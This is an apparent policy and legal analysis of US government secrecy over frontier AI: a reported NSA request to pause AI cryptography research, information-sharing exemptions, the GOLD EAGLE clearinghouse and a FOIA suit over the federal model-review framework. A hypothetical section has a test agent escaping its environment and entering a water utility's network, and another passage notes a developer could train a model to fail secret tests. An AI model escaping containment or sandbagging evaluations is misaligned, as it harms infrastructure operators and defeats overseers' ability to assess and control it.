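*The New York Times* reported the request the next day, citing people familiar with the matter. According to the summary in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the NSA had in recent weeks asked both companies to stop work on the subject and leave anything further to a small, dedicated team that would coordinate closely with the agency. The *Financial Times* reported much the same, although the account in Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) describes a choice between pausing the work and restricting it to small teams, which would be a significantly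 milder request. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request as of 4 December.

OpenAI may have already imposed part of the restriction on itself. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told staff in mid-November to stop using its AI systems on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography. He reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". It's unclear whether the NSA had made its request by then.

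There is better evidence for the discovery than for the request. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid. Two people familiar with the companies' disclosures told the same newspaper that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the version of RSA that many websites and banks use.

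Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the discovery in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

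The companies also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are strengthening safeguards so that their commercial and internal models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not mention a request to pause. They defended this kind of testing as good practice and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. So the companies have clearly agreed to keep the methods secret, but it is unknown whether they have stopped looking for more weaknesses.

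The public learned of the discovery within weeks of the reported request, but the technical details were still secret on 5 December. Other companies know a little more than the public. Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that his firm had been briefed and added, "No, we can’t give you all the details yet" (Associated Press, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). According to Sabah, the briefed companies asked the government for more detail.

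Everyone else had to guess. Bitcoin fell below $52,000, cybersecurity stocks rose, and rumours spread that AI was close to solving P versus NP, an open problem whose solution could undermine much of modern encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements of 5 December as a coordinated attempt to calm things down after a week in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger. Secrecy can't be blamed for all the market losses, since full publication might have frightened investors more. But when the lattice papers caused a similar, smaller alarm, cryptographers could answer it with specifics.

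Foreign governments have also learned something, as Flyorov did in 1942. They know that AI models can find real weaknesses in current cryptography and that the NSA takes the results seriously. They can also infer roughly where to look, because the companies said that the new standards use different mathematics from the vulnerable systems. The companies could hardly have avoided this, since telling people to replace their encryption implies that something may be wrong with it.

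### No order to challenge

The government could not easily have forced the same result. Neither the classification rules nor the Invention Secrecy Act covers private research that nobody has tried to patent, and export controls don't let officials order an American company to stop studying mathematics. A compulsory pause would almost certainly need a new law, and that law would face the constitutional problem that the Justice Department's lawyers identified in 1978.

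The government needs no legal authority to ask a company to keep research secret. If the company agrees, there is no order for a judge to review or for the government to renew by a deadline, and no official has to sign a finding of harm. The companies also broke no transparency duty by keeping the methods secret, because the models were unreleased and a dangerous discovery is not in itself a critical safety incident.

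A request from a powerful agency may also carry an implied threat. Neither newspaper is reported to have said that the NSA threatened anyone, and the companies say they went to the government first. But in June an export-control directive had led Anthropic to shut off two models, and OpenAI sells services for the Pentagon's classified networks. Executives at both companies would know, without being told, what the government could do if they refused.

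Caputo and colleagues quote Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as saying on 5 December that frontier companies must act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". The accord is an unenforceable agreement on safety controls that both companies signed in September 2026. Clayton came close to treating this voluntary promise as an obligation. If a company refused a future request, officials could accuse it of breaking its word.

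The First Amendment limits informal government pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of books it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf, though they may try to persuade them. An AI company could sue on these grounds, but it would need evidence of a threat and would have to be willing to fight the government, which is an important customer as well as a regulator.

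Outsiders would have even more trouble challenging such a request in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing their posts. The Supreme Court ruled that the users lacked standing to sue because they had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to cause them future harm. A cryptographer who wanted to read OpenAI's unpublished findings would face the same objection, since OpenAI has its own reasons to keep them secret.

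A FOIA request would probably fail too. After hackers in China broke into Google's systems, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the NSA for its communications with the company. The agency refused to confirm or deny that it had any. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2012, relying on a 1959 statute that protects information about the NSA's activities.

The reported arrangement could also stop being voluntary. If the small teams used classified material from the NSA, their members would need clearances, and the government could classify whatever they produced with it. The NSA has spent months running its own AI-assisted tests of cryptographic standards and keeps the results secret, so it has material it could share on those terms. A researcher who joined a team because their employer agreed to a government request could then face prison for describing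 the team's results.

### The case for withholding flaws

OpenAI and Anthropic have a good defence for what they have done so far. Security researchers routinely tell a software company about a flaw in private and give it time to write a fix before they publish. Google's security team normally allows 90 days. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a serious weakness in the system that directs computers to websites. Publishing it immediately would have helped criminals more than anyone else. He spent months working secretly with the affected companies, which released a coordinated fix in July. The details leaked about two weeks later, when many users were already protected.

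The argument is at least as strong for a weakness in the mathematics that protects much of the internet. AI companies are also targets for thieves. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* warns that someone could steal a new code-breaking method from the laboratory that found it. Keeping the method within a small group reduces that risk, even if the company intends to publish later.

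A pause in research is harder to defend than a delay in publication. Kaminsky kept quiet about his flaw, but nobody asked him to stop looking for others. If Goldwasser is right that adversaries will make similar discoveries, pausing could leave them ahead. But someone could steal any new attack that an AI company finds, and the rest of the internet can't yet defend against it. A short pause while the companies improve their security seems reasonable, but an indefinite one would need a much better public explanation than anyone has given.

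The NSA is also an awkward choice to supervise the work, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. It reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft. In April 2017 hackers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and in May other attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. This time the agency did warn the public quickly, and it has urged people to stop using old encryption, which suggests it doesn't plan to exploit the new weaknesses for long. Still, an agency that sees every result first will sometimes have reasons to keep one secret other than allowing time to fix the weakness.

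An independent group could check those decisions. Anthropic, for example, showed the lattice papers to outside cryptographers before publication, and they could tell everyone else how serious the work was. The companies have not named an outside reviewer for the secret findings, although one could examine them under a promise of confidentiality.

OpenAI and Anthropic have not given a publication date. A software company can release a fix in weeks, but replacing the internet's cryptography takes years. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography. If the two companies wait until then, they will keep their methods secret for about nine years.

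## Do the exemptions for critical-infrastructure information cover AI companies?

When a company tells the government about a weakness in a power grid or a bank's network, several laws let officials keep the report secret. Most of these laws protect information according to its subject, so they would cover some of what AI companies report. A frontier developer can use them when its model finds a flaw in a utility's computers, even if the developer is not critical infrastructure itself. But these laws mostly restrict what officials do with the report. The company can usually still discuss the flaw, and a state can still ask the company for an account of it.

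### The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002

Since 2001, federal law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "physical or virtual", so vital to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The 2002 Act, part of the law that created the Department of Homeland Security, protects information that is "not customarily in the public domain" and concerns the security of such infrastructure.

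The statute, reproduced in CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Information*, uses broad definitions. Critical-infrastructure information can concern an actual or threatened attack, or the ability to withstand one, including security tests and risk assessments. It can also concern past breakdowns and repairs, if they relate to an attack. The statute also covers "protected systems", which can be almost any service, computer or program that directly or indirectly affects whether an infrastructure facility can keep working.

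The 2002 Act protects information only if a company submits it to the Department of Homeland Security voluntarily, meaning that the department has not used a legal power to demand it. Information that an agency relies on when it grants a licence or permit does not qualify, and neither do statements made during regulatory proceedings. Voluntary federal oversight of AI can therefore be more secret than compulsory oversight. If Congress required a licence to release a frontier model, the Act would not protect the safety data in the application, though other exemptions might.

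The company must also mark the document with a statement that it is submitting the information voluntarily and expects protection under the Act. If it briefs officials orally, it must send a similar written statement within a reasonable time. The department treats marked material as protected until it decides otherwise, so a company risks little by claiming protection for information that may not qualify.

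Under the U.S. Code (2024), nobody can obtain a protected submission through FOIA, and the name of the company that sent it is also secret. If the department shares the submission with a state, the state may not release it under its own records law and may use it only to protect infrastructure or pursue a crime. If the company submitted it in good faith, no government or private party may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. Congress and its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, can still see it. A federal employee who knowingly discloses it without authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be fired.

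The main exception is for information that someone obtains independently. If a state inspector finds the same weakness, or a journalist hears about it from an engineer, the Act doesn't stop them from using that information. A company also can't satisfy a separate federal reporting duty by pointing to its voluntary submission. The government may warn the public about a threat, as long as it conceals the source and any proprietary details.

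### Would companies share weaknesses or bury them?

Private companies own most American infrastructure, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the government wanted to know where that infrastructure was vulnerable. Industry groups said their members would not describe their weak points if a competitor, a plaintiff's lawyer or a terrorist could request the information. President George W. Bush proposed a fairly simple FOIA exemption. A House committee then expanded it considerably, adding some of the other protections industry had asked for, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

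Opponents, including journalists, librarians and environmental groups, argued that FOIA already protected confidential business information that companies volunteered. They also argued that the new wording would let a company hide a danger by reporting it. Senator Patrick Leahy called the provision the most severe weakening of FOIA in its 36-year history. He and two colleagues, one of them a Republican, had negotiated a narrower version that protected voluntary submissions from FOIA requests but did not limit lawsuits or override state records laws. Congress passed the broader House text instead.

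The exception for independently obtained information answers much of the opponents' concern, but only if somebody outside the company knows where to look. People living near a chemical plant might notice a smell, but they are much less likely to notice that an AI agent has been inside the local water company's network. On the supporters' side, the promise of secrecy did not produce a large number of reports. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office was still urging the department to get more companies to use the programme.

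A California case tested the limits of this secrecy. In 2006 the California First Amendment Coalition, an open-government group, asked Santa Clara County for its digital map of land parcels, streets and buildings. The county had been selling the map at high prices and did not want to provide it for the cost of copying. During the dispute, the county submitted the map to the Department of Homeland Security, which accepted it as protected critical infrastructure information. The county then argued that federal law barred it from releasing the map.

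In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2009), a state appeals court rejected this argument. It held that the 2002 Act's ban on state disclosure applies to governments that receive protected information from federal officials, so it didn't cover the county, which had submitted the information. The court also gave little weight to the county's security concerns because the county had already sold the map to private buyers.

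If other courts agree, an AI company can't keep its own files from being disclosed by sending a copy to the federal government. The decision doesn't bind courts in New York or Illinois, but it follows the wording of the statute closely. Companies may still try to use security laws to withhold information, as Bayer did with a maritime security law after a 2008 explosion at its West Virginia chemical plant.

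### The laws of 2015 and 2022

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers more technical material and also protects companies that share with each other. It applies to "cyber threat indicators", such as a description of a vulnerability or of how an attacker got in, and to "defensive measures" against them. Mayer Brown (2025) lists its main protections as limits on liability, exemption from FOIA, relief from antitrust law, and restrictions on how regulators use what companies share. The government has already used this Act to withhold its framework for reviewing frontier models.

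The Act has become unreliable because Congress has renewed it only for short periods. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it in November for less than three months. After another short lapse, President Trump signed a retroactive extension through September on 3 February 2026 (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). In September, a stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*), and Congress had announced no further renewal by 4 December. If the Act lapsed again, information that companies shared while it was in force would stay protected, but a company reporting a new flaw would need some other protection.

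The House's annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate's would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, wants any long renewal to ban government pressure to restrict speech. The dispute has little to do with AI, but the Act's wording needs attention. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance says the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he would add terms such as "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of another company's model.

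The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will replace voluntary reports with compulsory ones once the government finishes the rule that implements it. That rule was under White House review on 1 October 2026 and will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Companies in 16 sectors, except most small businesses, will have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Information technology is one of the sectors, so the rule would probably cover a large AI developer.

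These compulsory reports get strong protection too. They are exempt from FOIA and state records laws, and the government must remove the company's name before sharing information from them with the public. According to PolicyRisk, nobody can sue a company merely for filing a report, and courts can't use drafts the company wrote only to prepare the report. Governments generally can't base enforcement on information they obtained only from a report, but they can act on the same facts if they learn them another way.

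### Two other exemptions

Congress wrote 10 U.S.C. 130e in 2011 after the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy could not use a FOIA exemption for personnel matters to withhold data on explosives stored at a base in Washington State. The section lets the defence secretary withhold unclassified information that would reveal serious vulnerabilities in the Defense Department's own infrastructure. The secretary must first find, in writing, that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the case for secrecy, a balancing test that the 2002 Act does not require.

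A flaw in a model that runs part of a military base might meet this test, but the same flaw in a public chatbot could meet it only if exploiting the flaw would also disrupt defence operations.

Exemption 4, FOIA's protection for business information, is available to far more companies. The Supreme Court made it easier to use in *Argus Leader* (2019), voting six to three to drop the competitive-harm test that most lower courts had applied since the 1970s. The case began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps, and a grocers' trade group fought the release.

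Lower courts have since limited the exemption in ways that matter for AI accidents. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that, under a 2016 amendment to FOIA, an agency can withhold information under Exemption 4 only if it foresees that disclosure would harm the company's commercial or financial interests. That restores part of the old test. In 2023 the appeals court in Washington held that information isn't "commercial" just because its release would hurt a company's business. A company's embarrassment would therefore not be enough to justify withholding a report that a model deceived its developers.

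Exemption 4 also protects a document less than the 2002 Act does once the government has it. The exemption lets an agency refuse a FOIA request, but it doesn't prevent a state from using the document to fine the company, or a plaintiff from using it in court.

### Is a frontier developer critical infrastructure?

No statute expressly extends the exemptions for critical-infrastructure information to AI companies. AI is not one of the 16 critical-infrastructure sectors. A frontier developer fits within the information technology sector, but that doesn't make everything it owns vital to the country. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, refers to "the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure" as separate groups. This is weak evidence, since a company can belong to both and an executive order can't change what a statute means.

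Whether a data centre counts as critical infrastructure should depend on what it runs. The case is strong if hospitals and payment systems would stop working without it. It is much weaker for a data centre that a developer uses only to train its next model, however expensive the facility is, because destroying it would delay the company's product without immediately disrupting anyone else.

Model weights fit the definition worst. The statutory test concerns incapacity or destruction, but the usual fear about weights is that somebody will copy them, which leaves the original working. Weights would come closer to the definition if essential services depended on a particular model, and a model that helps to control a power station could already be a "protected system". The House defence bill would add definitions of AI and critical infrastructure to the 2015 Act, according to MeriTalk's *Industry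 Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but that wouldn't automatically change the 2002 Act.

Whether the developer itself counts as critical infrastructure often won't matter. If a company tests whether its model can break into the controllers that run water pumps, the results describe how well real infrastructure would resist an attack, so the company can volunteer them to the Department of Homeland Security and claim protection. A general score on a hacking benchmark is harder to fit into the Act, because it measures what the model can do and may reveal nothing about a particular system. If companies routinely publish such scores in system cards, the scores are also "customarily in the public domain", and the Act doesn't protect information that is.

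### GOLD EAGLE

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in voluntary cooperation with the AI industry and infrastructure operators. The White House announced the clearinghouse, named GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July 2026. It is meant to prevent organisations from duplicating each other's software scans, check the flaws that AI models find, and get the most urgent fixes to the people who need them. The White House (2026) says it uses the government's "existing authorities and resources", so it needed no new statute. In the same announcement, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth described the effort as "bringing a wartime footing to the cyber domain".

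The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, later launched the software that handles incoming reports. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, the software removes duplicates and passes suitable reports to VINCE, CISA's existing system for coordinating the disclosure of flaws. This is encouraging for transparency because, under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the agency, the maker of the flawed software and the person who found the flaw aim to publish at the same time. If the maker doesn't respond, CISA can publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact it.

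It is less clear how much of GOLD EAGLE's work will follow that process. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) notes that the announcement did not specify who the participants were, how long findings would stay among them, or whether a software company could tell its own customers about a flaw. Experts thought the government had promised too much, though they expected some help with deciding which flaws to fix first (Geller, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026).

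The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes GOLD EAGLE as housed in the Treasury, but the 2002 Act protects submissions to the Department of Homeland Security. A marked report that goes through CISA can qualify for protection, but an email to a Treasury official probably can't. For the email, the company might instead rely on the 2015 Act while it remains in force, on Exemption 4, or on a contract. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises participants to check that what they share falls within the 2015 Act, and warns that courts might later subpoena vulnerability data.

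### An agent breaks into a water utility

Suppose that in February 2027 an AI laboratory is testing an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The agent gets out of its test environment and enters a water utility's network through a flaw in remote-access software. It reads some files but doesn't touch the pumps, and nobody is hurt. The laboratory discovers this the next morning and decides to tell GOLD EAGLE.

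GOLD EAGLE takes reports of vulnerabilities. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a law firm's alert republished by Mondaq, says that an active incident should go through the existing reporting channels. The laboratory should therefore report the flaw to GOLD EAGLE and the break-in separately to CISA. If it reports only the flaw, officials may fix the software without learning that an AI agent had escaped and used it.

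If the laboratory marked both reports and sent them through CISA, the government would keep its copies and the laboratory's name secret. The protection would cover the record of what the agent did inside the utility and, until the coordinated disclosure, the technical description of the flaw. It would probably also cover the explanation of how the agent got out, because that helps explain an attack on infrastructure. An appendix on the laboratory's general training methods would have a much weaker claim to protection. A journalist who filed a FOIA request would probably get nothing useful from any of these documents. Congress could see them, and prosecutors could use them because the 2002 Act gives no immunity from criminal law.

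The laboratory might not have to report the break-in to any state. Since nobody was hurt, the break-in would be a critical safety incident only if it fell into the category for models that deceive their developers. If it did, telling GOLD EAGLE would satisfy the state reporting duties only if the states had accepted an equivalent federal system.

A state attorney general could also use ordinary investigative powers to demand the laboratory's logs, and a utility regulator could question the water company. The state could use logs it obtained from the laboratory to seek a fine under its AI law, but it could not use a protected copy of the same logs from CISA for that purpose. The 2015 Act shouldn't change this much, because its limits on regulators protect "lawful activities", and entering a utility's network without permission is hard to describe as lawful.

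The laboratory could publish its own account of the incident, because the 2002 Act punishes federal employees who disclose protected submissions but does not bind the company that made them. It could describe the agent's behaviour in its next system card and explain which safeguard failed. It should wait for a fix before publishing details of the flaw. An agreement with the utility might also require the laboratory to get consent before naming it. If the laboratory had signed GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation, it would have to check whether they forbid disclosures that the statutes allow.

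The utility's customers might also find out through a state records request, because many American water utilities are public bodies covered by state records laws. Under the reasoning in the Santa Clara case, a utility could not refuse a request just because it had sent the same documents to the federal government. It might still have grounds to withhold some of them, because states often have their own exemptions for information about security weaknesses.

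## How secret is the federal review of frontier models already?

The executive order that set up the federal review of frontier models is public, but the rules that the government and the companies follow under it are not. The order classified only the tests. The White House has also withheld the finished framework for the review and the names of the organisations that get early access to new models. It has done so in peacetime, and it describes the programme as voluntary.

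### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration had abruptly pulled an earlier version a few weeks before, when technology executives were already at the White House for the ceremony. Mondaq reports that the administration had also considered giving the government 90 days to review a new model, but the signed order allows up to 30.

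Section 3 of the White House text gave officials 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of a model's cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that was dangerously good at biology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the review.

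The second task was to design a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any trusted partner gets it. The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. Ordinary customers may wait longer than 30 days, because the partners' early access comes after the government's.

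The order doesn't require anyone to announce that a model is covered. It allows officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but a company that received a classified assessment could not put it in a system card.

Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. This protection is limited, because the section doesn't restrict the government's other powers and the order creates no rights enforceable in court. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Later that month, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit its new models to trusted partners, according to a CNBC report cited in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). Mondaq warns that taking part may be close to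 mandatory in practice, since a developer that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

### A framework for participants only

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. On 3 August an unnamed White House official confirmed this to reporters but would not describe the contents, adding that their being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day the White House went over the document with invited companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Three people familiar with the discussions said there was no plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

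Outsiders rely mainly on accounts from people briefed on those meetings, which Protect Democracy's memorandum summarises. The framework reportedly applies to closed models whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security, without clearly defining either part of that test. The administration was already considering adding open models, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment that logged all access, and officials from several parts of the administration would review it.

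The framework would also restrict the developer's own employees from using the model during the review. That would make the model harder to steal, but it could deprive a safety team of weeks of testing shortly before release, when state law requires the company to publish a summary of its risk assessments. The framework may make an exception for safety staff, but nobody outside the programme can check whether it does.

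### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, sent FOIA requests on 7 August to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asks for the text of the framework, the names of participants and the legal authority for the programme, and for the same information about the vulnerability clearinghouse GOLD EAGLE. It also asks the agencies to release any part of a document that they can separate from the secret parts.

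Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks "the unclassified procedural and contractual architecture" of the review. It does not ask for the classified tests or the threshold.

The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for the records. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau missed the ten-day deadline for deciding whether to expedite the request, and the science office asked Protect Democracy to resubmit it by another route. On 1 September the group sued in federal court in Washington and asked the judge to order a response by the end of the month. It argued that the information would soon be stale, because each new model would go through the review under rules that nobody outside could examine. California's legislature was also about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

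The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the cyber director's office answered for all four agencies that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages. It claimed that every page was exempt and that it could not release any part separately.

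The answer came with a "Vaughn index", the list an agency gives a court to justify each document it withholds. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small AI news site Bot Mutiny, describes the index's contents.

| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
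| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before release | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

By 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework, officials were telling companies which partners could have early access. Even without the documents, these dates show that the criteria officials were using then did not come from the final rules.

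The index lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy asked for them. The only record it lists on the legal authority for either programme is the draft order. Either the search was too narrow, or these agencies have no final document explaining what law they are acting under.

### What the government has to prove

In a FOIA case, the agency has to justify its secrecy, and the judge decides the question afresh. The judge can rely on sworn statements from officials or read the documents in private.

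To use Exemption 1, the government must show that the information is classified, not just sensitive. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, holds that information must meet the criteria in Executive Order 13526 and be "properly classified" under it. The government may have difficulty showing this for the framework, because a White House official has reportedly called it unclassified and officials shared it with companies, whose staff may not all have had clearances.

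The government could answer that the official was wrong, and courts rarely treat an anonymous remark to a journalist as an official disclosure. Officials can also classify a document after somebody requests it, but only one document at a time, and an agency head, a deputy or a designated senior official must take part in the decision or direct it. In its letter, the government warns of "grave damage" to national security, a phrase that matches none of the three levels in the classification order. Even a deferential judge can insist on knowing who classified the framework, when and at what level.

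Exemption 3 applies when a statute requires secrecy and the records fall under that statute. Intelligence agencies can often meet this test easily. In a 2025 case summarised by the Department of Justice (2025), the intelligence director's office relied on a law protecting "intelligence sources and methods", and the judge could resolve Exemptions 1 and 3 by asking essentially the same question.

Here the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 instead. The Act protects threat indicators and defensive measures shared with the government, but the framework came from the government. A page on how to guard a model against theft might count as a defensive measure, but it's hard to see how the definition of a covered model or a list of the organisations allowed to use one could qualify.

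Exemption 4, for confidential business information, gives the government a better case for withholding the trusted partners' names. The government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. A company may well keep its customer list private, and a competitor could use it. But under the order, developers and officials choose the partners together, so the selection is partly the government's. A judge might protect the names and still order officials to release any explanation of how they chose them. The exemption would also be hard to apply to a partner that had announced its own access.

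The draft order of 24 May is a clear example of what Exemption 5 protects, particularly because it includes discussions with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The draft might show how the administration's legal thinking changed before the signing, but the exemption exists to protect that sort of discussion.

That protection doesn't fit the finished framework well. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court held that Exemption 5 generally doesn't let agencies withhold the rules and decisions they apply. The government also claims the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request for the framework and told The Daily Signal that the agencies involved have no executive privilege.

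In 2013, two judges on the federal trial court in Washington reached different results on whether FOIA required the release of presidential directives. One ordered the release of an unclassified directive on foreign development because the White House had circulated it well beyond the president's close advisers. The other held that FOIA did not cover a Bush administration cybersecurity directive because it was not an agency record, though the NSA released it the next year while the case was on appeal. The AI framework looks more like the first directive, since several agencies helped write it and companies outside the government have seen it.

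Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions when it reported on the index on 6 November, and there appears to have been none since. If the judge rules on the exemptions, the government will probably be allowed to withhold the draft order and has a fair chance of keeping the partners' names secret. Its case for withholding all seven pages of the framework is much weaker.

### The testing centre stops publishing

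The federal government used to publish some of its findings about AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department unit that tested frontier models with the developers' cooperation. On 5 May 2026 the department announced that Microsoft, Google and xAI would submit new models for testing before release. The department later removed the announcement from its website, as The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports.

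In June, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports while they put the executive order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Gizmodo. The officials reportedly feared that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says the centre was still not publishing its research in November, after the 60 days of drafting during which a pause would have been easy to defend.

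By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politics influence the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

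Objections to the pause have come from both parties. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House on 30 June to let the centre resume publication (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). His office's *CAISI Letter* praises the centre for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones. This is a national security argument for openness, because an American company choosing between a cheap Chinese model and an American one can't use a warning that stays inside the government.

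Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Department in August to ask why it had blocked the reports. He also cited a preliminary evaluation by the American centre and its British counterpart, which found that safeguards on the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, so some findings may still have been reaching the public. But the public has lost a regular source of test results that did not come from the companies.

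### Will the White House accord make anything public?

The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September could provide another source. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to press reports. In the Associated Press's account, Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

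It is also unclear whether the public will see what the auditors find. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable, so a company could publish a full audit report, a one-page summary or nothing. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish a redacted audit report. The public will probably learn more from those reports than under the accord, unless companies choose to disclose more than the accord calls for.

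An auditor paid by a company also has different incentives from a government laboratory. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit the access of outside evaluators or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asks what role is left for government testing if companies set up their own evaluations or hire somebody else to do them. The government may currently learn more from its own tests than an auditor would, but it isn't publishing the results.

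### Which parts need to be secret?

The government has good reasons to classify the test questions. A developer that knew them could train its model to answer them, and a high score would then no longer show general skill. It could also train the model to fail if it wanted to avoid the review. If the tests used real flaws that nobody had fixed, publishing them would also give attackers a list of targets. Outsiders can't find mistakes in secret tests, but the government could reduce this problem by showing the tests to researchers with clearances.

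The threshold is a closer call. A bare score would tell attackers very little, but a developer could aim just below it.

None of this applies to the basic rules, such as who reviews a model, how long it takes, what happens if the developer disagrees and how an organisation becomes a trusted partner. "There is no good reason to hide how the program works", Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily Signal, although he accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), written to the president on 9 September, also concedes that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but asks it to publish the framework.

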